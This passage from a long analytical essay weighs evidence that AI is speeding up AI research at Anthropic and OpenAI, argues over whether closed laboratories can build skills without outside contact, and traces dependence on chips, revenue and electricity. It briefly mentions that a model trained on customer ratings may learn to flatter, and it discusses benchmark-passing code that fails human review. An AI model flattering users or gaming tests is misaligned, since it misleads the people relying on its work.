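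Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason has some merit, because if the details would help competitors, publishing them might speed up what METR worries about. But the redactions leave outsiders with a conclusion about bottlenecks from people who were unsure of it, and no way to improve on it.

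### Objections to the doubling

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, because those are what benchmarks measure. A model can get much better at tasks with a clear right answer without getting better at deciding which experiment to run next. METR's staff list this among the reasons they may have overestimated the acceleration. But they also say that growth in the index has sometimes understated how much more models can achieve in practice.

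A second worry is that Anthropic's progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. METR's staff raise this themselves, and I can't see an easy way to address it when the comparison is between one company and its own past.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, offers another, more ordinary explanation for the jump to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic may simply have trained a bigger model than usual, with more compute than the trend would predict, in which case the gain would be temporary. The analysis adds that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores on its own index. METR staff later saw the compute figures and ruled out faster growth in training compute, and the models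 after Mythos made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. This evidence addresses the first point better than the second, because METR still relied on Anthropic's index.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

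METR's reviewers had also read a private version of the report, which was less reassuring. By Brinsa's account, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, and they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes them as writing that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

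Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but is speaking for herself, goes further. From her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own account of where it stands.

Part of this disagreement may be about what to count. METR's figure of 1.9 measures Anthropic's progress against its own past, whereas the August report compares progress with AI to progress without it. On the arithmetic above, AI multiplies the overall pace by about 1.6 and the pace of software by about 2.1. Both numbers are probably a little low, because the older period also included some help from AI. Anthropic is close enough to a doubling that whether it has reached one depends on the definition used.

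METR had criticized Anthropic's measurements before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February edition of the risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report did not establish this. The report cited a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary of the results had miscounted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before AI could do all the research. METR now thinks that roughly this has happened.

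Anthropic has since added a measure of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) gives the August figure as 26%. None of the tasks measured ran without human involvement. The share measures delegation, so we can't infer from it how much faster the research goes.

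### A second laboratory

OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if AI explains the acceleration at Anthropic, OpenAI should show something similar. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second report in the series, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November with more detailed figures.

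OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. Researchers who have learned what agents do well will give them fewer tasks that the agents are likely to fail.

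Success varies a great deal with the kind of work:

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The second and fourth rows come from an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

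Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most with jobs like making existing programs run faster. Code for running models, at the bottom of the table, sounds like that kind of work, yet agents finish only a quarter of it unaided. Perhaps researchers hand over harder jobs there, or perhaps a lot of this code has to fit into large existing systems, where it must do much more than pass a test to be usable.

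People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers on pretraining (the main phase of training) credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September, while models helped implement them. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. One interviewee had no confidence that the human advantage would last long.

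This evidence relies on a small number of people remembering where their ideas came from, which is hard even when no AI is involved. Still, it broadly agrees with what Anthropic staff told METR. They said that AI mostly assists researchers, and that there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. According to iXBT, the median answers were 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in their polls. The 40% answer may be too low, since few people like to say they would give up colleagues. But respondents had to weigh the agents against their team or compute, while the emoji votes required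 no such comparison.

Multiplying labour by 1.7 would speed up overall progress only a little. With the equal weights and the elasticity of 1 that Davidson and Houlden assume, research output is multiplied by the square root of 1.7, or about 1.3. If half of AI progress comes from software, the overall pace then rises by about 15%. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index shows the best models improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The close match is partly luck, because the two versions of the index may use different tests and they cover different periods, but neither figure is close to a doubling.

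The evidence points to a large acceleration at Anthropic and a slight one at OpenAI, though both laboratories rely on agents. Anthropic may have got more out of AI than OpenAI has, but I suspect that Anthropic's slow start explains part of the difference. If so, METR's headline figure overstates how much AI is speeding up progress across the industry. For now, the safest reading seems to be an acceleration somewhere between the two, with AI as the main cause at Anthropic.

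Two further pieces of evidence from November make it unlikely that there is no effect, though they do not settle its size. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's safety framework defines that level as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. When the company asked 28 researchers to make much the same comparison, 27 preferred its latest internal model to a human engineer plus a model from 2024. In METR's 20 November update on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

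### Progress before release

Anthropic's unreleased models are good evidence for the separating reply. Models 2, 3 and 4 improved on their predecessors before any customer had used them, and including them raised the estimate of acceleration. Nobody outside the company had to recognise these systems, sign agreements with them or give them access to anything. So if a version of the standing argument says that AI cannot contribute to AI research until society admits it as a participant, it is wrong about what already happens at Anthropic.

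The evidence that AI systems can improve AI by themselves is weaker. At both companies, people still choose the priorities and supply most of the main ideas, and those people have contracts, bank accounts and door passes. The measurements support only the claim that a system without institutional access of its own can speed up the work of researchers who have it.

The measurements also don't show what would happen in a sealed laboratory. METR's staff ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause, but Anthropic's compute was still growing. The company was also hiring, and it had paying customers and outside data throughout. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026) estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. He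 points out that more revenue means more money for compute. No laboratory has come close to the conditions of Cunningham and colleagues' test, in which outside inputs stop growing.

The same applies to the absence of bottlenecks. METR's staff expected that a company able to keep buying compute and data would not run short of either within 12 months. The unreleased models had also been kept from customers only briefly. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR published in November, about four months later, and Anthropic kept selling its other models during that time.

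## Identify the skills that can only be learned from outside contact

Anthropic's unreleased models improved before any customer had used them, but METR measured that improvement on well-specified tasks. A laboratory can easily check on its own whether a program runs, but it has much more trouble checking whether a model could calm an angry customer or pick the right drug to test. The strongest argument that access limits slow capability growth, as well as external impact, starts from this difference. If some skills need practice on people and things outside the laboratory, a model without that contact will stop getting better at them, however much computing power it has.

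### Reed's argument

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, sets out this case in the most detail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed accepts that AI systems may soon do all AI research. He denies that this would quickly produce general superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in nearly every field. His argument has five steps:

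1. A person or a machine can master most tasks only by practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have no data on which a model could practise.
3. Better *sample efficiency*, which means learning more from each example, will not help where there are no examples.
4. Simulation will not help either. Automated researchers could not tell whether a model had improved at a task they did not understand, and some of the data consist of choices that people in a market have yet to make.
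5. So the data for most skills outside coding will come only from deploying AI throughout the economy.

For the first step, Reed points to how uneven AI abilities are, citing models that beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lose at noughts and crosses. He also describes how companies now teach models new skills with *reinforcement learning environments*, which are practice tasks scored automatically so that training can reward success. Mechanize, which builds these environments, describes an engineer spending a week on one that corrects a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks companies would not need to do this if gaining one ability also gave a model the others.

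The second step depends on the difference between doing a job and writing about it. The internet is full of advice on negotiation but has almost no step-by-step records of negotiations that worked. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Coding is the main exception, because a program's text is the work itself and programmers have published enormous amounts of it. He guesses that bringing models to their present coding ability without the internet would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other jobs are still where coding would be without the internet.

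The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view by trying to use language models on his show. Patel (2025) found them passable at rewriting transcripts and choosing clips, but they did not improve as his human editors had. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next student, who has also never played. No notes would be good enough for this to work. He argues that the models lack *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from their work after training ends.

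Patel expects the problem to be solved, with even odds by 2032, and thinks a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" would follow. Copies of a model would do many different jobs and pool what they learned from each. They might become superintelligent with no further advance in algorithms. The separating reply assumes that capability can grow first and affect the world later. In Patel's version, the copies must already be working in the world, because they become more capable by doing their jobs.

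Reed also quotes the AI policy researcher Herbie Bradley's objection to treating AI laboratories "as a black box separate from the world". But Bradley's longer essay contains some of the best replies to Reed.

### Does practice at code and mathematics carry over?

If training on tasks that a laboratory can check made models better at everything else, Reed's first step would fail. Bradley (2025), in *Glimpses of AI Progress*, thinks some of this happens. DeepSeek trained its r1 model by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and the model learned to question an idea, go back and try another. Bradley observes that r1 reasons in much the same way when asked for a story, although DeepSeek clearly had not used this method to train it on stories. He does not measure whether this reasoning improves the stories.

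Two experiments from 2025 did measure transfer, with mixed results. Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics did not show matching gains elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Training with reinforcement learning improved the model in other fields too, whereas training it to imitate worked solutions often made it lose general abilities.

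Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields and trained models on different mixtures of them. The models readily improved at mathematics, code and science, even when the training problems came from other fields. They didn't improve much at logic puzzles, simulation problems or questions about tables unless they trained on those kinds of problems. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, which had already included a lot of mathematics, code and science.

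This second result fits Reed's view fairly well. Reinforcement learning seems to draw out abilities that a model already has some basis for, and to do less where that basis is weak. But both experiments used models that are small by current standards, and every task had a written answer that a computer could mark. They provide little evidence about whether a model that excels at mathematics would make a better hospital manager, and no published experiment seems to have tested anything like that at the scale of the leading models.

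Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, infers from AI companies' spending that they do not expect an automated researcher to easily pick up skills such as making consultants' slides. A laboratory does not need to teach a model these skills to automate its own research, so Patel reasons that it would not pay for the training now if the skills would come easily later. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in a year. But at least part of this spending has a simpler explanation. Customers pay for good slides today, and a company that expected excellent transfer in two years would still want that revenue in the meantime.

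### Learning more from less

Reed's third step holds when the data are absent, because even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency is no use without examples. But if a job has left behind a thousandth as much useful material as coding has, the same gain would make up the whole difference. Many jobs look more like this. Courts publish judgments, companies publish accounts and medical journals publish trial results. These records leave out a great deal, and Reed is right that much of the material describes the work instead of recording it, but better algorithms could still help where data are scarce rather than absent.

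Human learning is evidence that AI could learn far more efficiently. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's June post, estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations of computation and expects training runs to reach 10^27 soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. He thinks a method that learned as efficiently as the best humans, in both data and computation, would almost immediately lead to vastly superhuman AI. He also thinks AI systems could learn on the job much as people do, by noticing what went well and adjusting. Current systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree.

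This suggests a way around Reed's argument. A model might not need to master every job before it leaves the laboratory if it could learn new ones very quickly afterwards. Reed doubts that automated researchers could perfect such a model without a varied set of real problems on which to compare learning methods.

A laboratory can do more here than he acknowledges. It could remove everything about some field from a model's training data, then restore it a little at a time and measure how fast the model learns. It could repeat this with thousands of games, languages, programming tools and old scientific datasets. But it could not test whether a method that learns quickly from records also learns quickly from people who react to it, lie to it or change their minds.

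Patel has a different doubt. He finds it very implausible that an automated researcher that can't learn as a child does could discover how to build that ability, when human researchers have failed for most of a century. His argument is less convincing than it sounds, because engineers regularly build machines that do things the engineers cannot. One of *AI 2027*'s authors, who also replied to Patel's post, expects continual learning by the end of 2028 because AI will by then have accelerated AI research. That forecast depends on the strength of the software loop, which is uncertain. The heads of AI companies are divided too. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence agreed with Patel about the problem, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has sounded more hopeful about solving it.

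### Can a laboratory build the practice ground itself?

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because the rules of Go are enough to simulate the game perfectly. Reed's example of failed preparation is also a board game, *Twilight Imperium*. A game takes about twelve hours, so he plays rarely and spends weeks planning each one alone, and his plans fail almost immediately. But copies of an AI could play it against each other millions of times, because the rulebook specifies the whole game. Reed's comparison works only for activities that have no rulebook.

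Bradley thinks that imperfect simulators will often be good enough. Much office work happens in a few programs for email, documents, spreadsheets and messages, and a laboratory can build realistic copies of these. Where no exact check exists, as in legal writing, it can combine specialised models and rules of thumb into an approximate one. He warns that training too hard on the approximate check can reduce real performance, and that a language model alone will usually not be an adequate judge.

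AI could also speed up the building of these environments. The blog post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that AI systems will have some effect there, probably a substantial one, but that more reinforcement learning probably won't cause a sudden break in the trend. Bing Liu, head of research at Scale AI, says that building rich and realistic environments is now the bottleneck. Scale AI sells training data and evaluation services, so he has an interest in saying this, but he and Bradley agree that someone has to know what the real task is like before copying it.

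METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when the copy is slightly wrong. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem from a public software project and runs automatic tests on its fix. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. It did not tell the maintainers which fixes were human.

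The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so reviewers are inconsistent. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After the correction, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. Roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to use. Some were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke another part of the program or did not solve the problem.

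In the study, the rate at which maintainers accepted the models' fixes rose along with the benchmark scores, though perhaps more slowly. The study therefore does not support Reed's reading that a laboratory can raise a benchmark score without producing more usable work. The gap between the two widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available on release, the figure fell to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of widening.

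For capability growth, this trend matters more than the size of the gap. If a score is always 24 points too high, a closed laboratory can still use it to tell which of two models is better. The score would mislead the laboratory if further training kept raising it after the quality of the work had stopped improving, and METR's study was not designed to detect that.

METR also points out that each model had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually get to revise. It adds that better prompting would probably fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Tests can also err in the other direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests written for one particular fix may reject others that work equally well. METR looked for such cases among 27 problems and found one.

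METR obtained the better measurement by emailing strangers and paying four of them by the hour. A laboratory with no products on the market could do the same, so closing this gap takes a little outside contact, far less than deployment across the economy.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool that the health-records company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases. Four reviewers could not have discovered this by reading its output, because they would have needed to know which patients later developed sepsis.

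*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues formally that, under realistic conditions, training always produces some departure from the intended goal, however carefully developers specify it. This supports Reed's worry but does not settle how large the departure will be. It also applies to models that learn from real customers, since a model trained on customer ratings may learn to flatter.

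### What Hayek adds

Reed's last reason for doubting simulation comes from economics. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it requires is scattered among millions of people. One person knows about an idle machine, another about a supplier close to bankruptcy, and most of this never reaches a planner. Prices allow people to coordinate anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users use less of it without having to know why.

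The argument appeals to sceptics of a closed laboratory because a cleverer planner would face the same difficulty. Thinking Machines, an AI company, uses it in a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026), citing Hayek to say that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because useful knowledge is tacit, local and short-lived. Marginal Revolution's *Austrian economics and AI scaling* (2024) draws on the same tradition to argue that if knowledge is about how the parts of a system fit together, it makes little sense to call any one part three times smarter than before.

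In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) answer that powerful AI could write down local knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, and process far more of it than any planner could. The Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won't fix central planning* disputes this. But even if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right and AI makes this knowledge easier to collect, it would still need contact with the people who have the knowledge, and somebody would have to let it watch them.

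Reed also makes a stronger claim, that some of the knowledge does not exist until people act. He traces the idea to Ludwig von Mises and admits he may not fully understand it. Nobody can look up how many customers will buy a new product at a given price, because the customers have not decided. On this view, a simulator fails even with every record in the world.

Nobody knows in advance what customers will decide, but this limits forecasts more than it limits skill. Some human entrepreneurs are still much better than others at choosing which products to try, reading the early results and dropping the failures. A closed laboratory could improve a model at parts of this, for example by having it make choices using historical data before it sees the outcomes. But the laboratory could not stockpile knowledge of what customers in one city want this month, because that knowledge goes out of date.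 A model released last year therefore needs new contact with customers just as much as one that has never been released.

### The laboratory can arrange the contact

Even if Reed is right that many skills need outside practice, an AI system may not need institutional standing to get it. The laboratory can sign the contracts. It can buy environments, hire doctors and lawyers to demonstrate their work, or sell a product and learn from how customers use it. In a footnote, Reed mentions a more expensive option, in which an AI company builds its own factories and pays the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors.

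A laboratory can also give its models practice by using them itself. Its engineers use them to write code all day, and Reed concedes that some marketing, communications and legal work could provide practice in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, but the company learned what had gone wrong, and the model didn't have to register a business.

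Customers have some power over this arrangement. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects that once models learn mainly from use, laboratories will offer discounts to companies that allow training on their work, and may withhold their best models from companies that do not. Reed thinks owners of valuable data have not yet realised how strong their position is, and cites Ukraine, with its battlefield data, as an exception. If all such owners refused access, a laboratory would lose practice data even though it kept its chips, code and staff. Other people's rights over their data would then limit capability growth.

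Patel suspects that a laboratory's learning from deployment has diminishing returns. A thousand copies of a model working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the improvement might follow a power law. For example, if every tenfold increase in the number of copies halved the rate of mistakes, going from one copy to a thousand would cut the rate by 87.5%, and going from a thousand to a million would remove only another 11% of the original rate.

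With numbers like these, a laboratory would lose little of what it learns from outside use if a rule confined its model to a few approved partners, but nearly all of it under a complete ban. The loss from restricting use to a few partners would be greater in jobs where rare events matter most, because a mistake that arises once in a million cases is unlikely to come up among a thousand.

Delaying a release can also slow a model's learning. Patel notes that Anthropic had used Mythos internally since February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If models learned continually from their work, Mythos would have missed four months of lessons from public use, and a competitor with a slightly worse model could catch up by releasing it sooner. Most learning still happens before release, so delay holds models back less now than it may in the future.

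### Four skills compared

How much a closed laboratory can do to develop a skill depends on what feedback the skill needs, who controls that feedback and how long it takes to arrive. The table lists an early form of feedback for each skill and a later one that counts for more. The times for chips, drugs and companies are rough.

| Skill | Feedback | Who controls it | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
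| Writing code | Does it run and pass tests? | The laboratory | Seconds to hours |
| | Can others use and maintain it? | Maintainers and users | Days to months |
| Designing chips | Does the design work in simulation? | The laboratory, using licensed software | Hours to weeks |
| | Does the finished chip work? | A chip manufacturer | Several months |
| Developing a drug | Does it work in cells and animals? | The laboratory's own biologists or contractors | Days to months |
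| | Does it help patients safely? | Hospitals, patients and regulators | Years |
| Running a company | Do customers buy and do staff stay? | Customers and employees | Days to months |
| | Does the strategy succeed? | All of these, plus investors and competitors | Years |

The last column sets a minimum that extra computing power does not remove. If a skill takes a certain number of rounds of feedback, each of which has to finish before the next begins, then

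total time = number of rounds × time per round.

If learning a skill takes 20 rounds of trial and feedback, a coding model with ten-minute rounds finishes in under three and a half hours, a chip designer with four-month rounds needs nearly seven years, and a drug developer with five-year rounds needs a century. Running a thousand projects in parallel gives the model a thousand results per round, but it doesn't make the rounds shorter. Intelligence reduces the number of rounds needed, but only changes in the outside world can shorten each one. A more efficient learner might need only five rounds, but five rounds of clinical trials would still take 25 years.

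Coding is the easiest skill for a closed laboratory to teach its models without outside contact. The laboratory has the computers, the tests and many demanding users on its staff. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already give the kind of feedback on maintainability that METR had to pay for. A closed laboratory would lack users who are unlike programmers at an AI company, which matters for a hospital's booking system but hardly at all for software that trains models.

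Chip design is nearly as favourable up to the point of manufacture. Engineers test a chip's logic in simulation before making it, because mistakes in silicon are expensive. An AI could practise on millions of simulated designs, as long as the laboratory keeps its software licences and its confidential data on the manufacturer's process. The simulators are only as accurate as those data, though. Heat, defects and the share of chips that work are hard to predict for a new process. The model would learn about them only if a manufacturer agreed to make the chip, and then a few months later at the earliest.

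Any laboratory that can pay for early feedback on a drug can get it, and old trial results provide some practice at predicting the later feedback. That later feedback is slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The US Food and Drug Administration's public guide lists several months for the first phase of human trials, up to two years for the second and one to four years for the third. It also reports that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second and 25% to 30% of those pass the third, so only about 6% pass all three. A model that chose candidates perfectly would avoid the 94% that fail, but no one could confirm that its choices were perfect until patients had taken the drugs for years.

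Running a company is the strongest example for Reed's argument, because the feedback comes from people who respond to what the company does. A model can practise accounting, planning and even bargaining with copies of itself, but it cannot learn this way how a real union or competitor would react, and its own success would change their behaviour. Sales figures arrive quickly, so a model running a small real business could learn a good deal in a year. It might learn much less about decisions that a chief executive makes once a decade.

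A closed laboratory could therefore keep improving its models at coding, mathematics and most of chip design, and at office work as far as it can copy the software and hire people to judge the results. It could probably also make them faster at learning unfamiliar fields. It would struggle to improve their judgement about patients, markets and opponents much beyond what they can learn from existing records, and in medicine it would struggle even with good access. The skills it could keep improving include most of those needed to write better AI software. Reed's argument is therefore a good reason to expect lopsided models from a closed laboratory, but a much weaker reason to expect the software loop to slow down.

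## Trace how growth depends on new money, chips and electricity

A closed laboratory could keep improving the skills used to write better AI software, but only while it could pay outside suppliers for chips and electricity. How much losing those supplies would set it back depends on which parts of AI development AI has taken over.

### Three loops, and who has to cooperate

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and data, which leads to a better model that can improve them further. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines TSMC uses), so that existing factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and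 robots mine raw materials, build more factories and make more chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating on its own | Room for growth in effective compute | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude | Owners of existing chips and algorithms |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | 6 orders | Also chip companies and their suppliers in the US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
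| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 orders, using energy captured on Earth | Also mining, construction and energy companies, and the governments that regulate them |

Forethought's very rough estimate is that the chance of acceleration is about 75% if the first two loops run together and 90% if all three do. The software loop has the most room to grow and is the only one that can run inside a laboratory, but it is also the most likely to stall.

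The case for the chip technology loop is that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has historically produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. Forethought lowers this figure because AI would at first supply only the thinking, while hardware research also needs laboratories and equipment. Only about two of the six orders of magnitude are available within the current way of making chips. The case for the production loop is that if robots can build everything needed to make robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chips, and any improvement in the robots' design makes the loop accelerate.

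All of these odds exclude the effects of regulation and conflict. That matters little for the software loop, since a laboratory can retrain a model without planning permission, but a great deal for a chip factory, which needs land, water, a grid connection and several hundred suppliers. The 90% is best read as the chance that technology would allow acceleration if everybody cooperated. A sceptic who thinks the software loop will stall can therefore make a fairly strong case that outsiders would control the speed of whatever came next.

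### From customers to training runs

Funding for compute depends on deployment. A laboratory gets money from customers who pay to use its model, or from investors who expect that customers will. It spends the money on chips and power to train the next model, which attracts more customers.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives the most detailed public account of this chain. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the last row is the publication's own estimate.

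| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Compute for serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Customers have become the main source of money for Anthropic's next model. In early 2025 Anthropic spent twice as much on compute as its customers paid it, and investors made up the difference. A year later its revenue was almost double its compute bill. About 15 cents of each dollar of revenue went to compute for serving customers, and at least 36 cents went to compute for training, research and internal use.

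Anthropic still relies on investors' money, however. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. The money is meant to pay for compute that has been ordered but not yet received. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts the company's total spending commitments at $900.9 billion, with about half of it due before the end of 2030. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* notes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover commitments this large.

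The revenue figures are not equally reliable. A US prospectus normally contains audited accounts for full years and unaudited ones for the months since. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, reported in TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*, is therefore presumably audited, while the half-year figures in the table are presumably unaudited. The third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion comes from media reports. The largest figure, $81 billion at the end of October, is a "run rate", meaning a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, and no auditor checks it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives audited 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion for OpenAI, but that figure became public through journalists, not an official filing.

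On these figures, Anthropic's revenue grew by 147% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third. The slower rate would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. If growth kept slowing, though, the company could end up with more compute on order than its customers would pay for.

A few companies fill several roles in this chain. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. The same three companies rent it computing power. Google and the chip companies AMD and Broadcom have also invested in Anthropic, and Amazon has lent it money. Anthropic could lose chips, money and sales together if one of these partners turned against it, so a table that lists each input separately makes its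 position look safer than it is.

Electricity comes last in the chain and is perhaps the hardest part to speed up. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, Anthropic lists delays in connecting data centres to the grid among its risks, with permits, legal challenges and supply problems as possible causes.

### Two cases of refusal

Governments have already refused both chips and power, and in neither case did the refusal depend on the legal status of an AI system.

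In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia designed new chips that stayed just within the limits, and a year later the government tightened the limits to cover those too. It has since changed the rules several times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. The controls applied to every laboratory in China, however good its software and however many customers it had. But they did not remove chips already in the country, and for years they did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres abroad.

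The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek kept building models despite limits on its access to chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. That same year the company trained V3, the model on which it built r1, using 2,048 of the chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first set of rules. Nobody can say how much better V3 would have been with unlimited chips, but the case shows that a capable laboratory can still do a lot with the hardware it has when it can't buy new hardware.

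The controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more in the long run, because they affect the two feedback loops that extend beyond the laboratory. A Chinese company might use AI to design excellent chips and still lack the machines to make them.

The second case concerns electricity. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told state regulators to stop approving grid connections for new data centres until they had audited the projects. ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, postponed a study that would have decided how much power the first group of applicants could have, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that more than 1,800 projects were waiting. Together they had asked for 474 gigawatts, on a grid whose record peak demand was 91 gigawatts.

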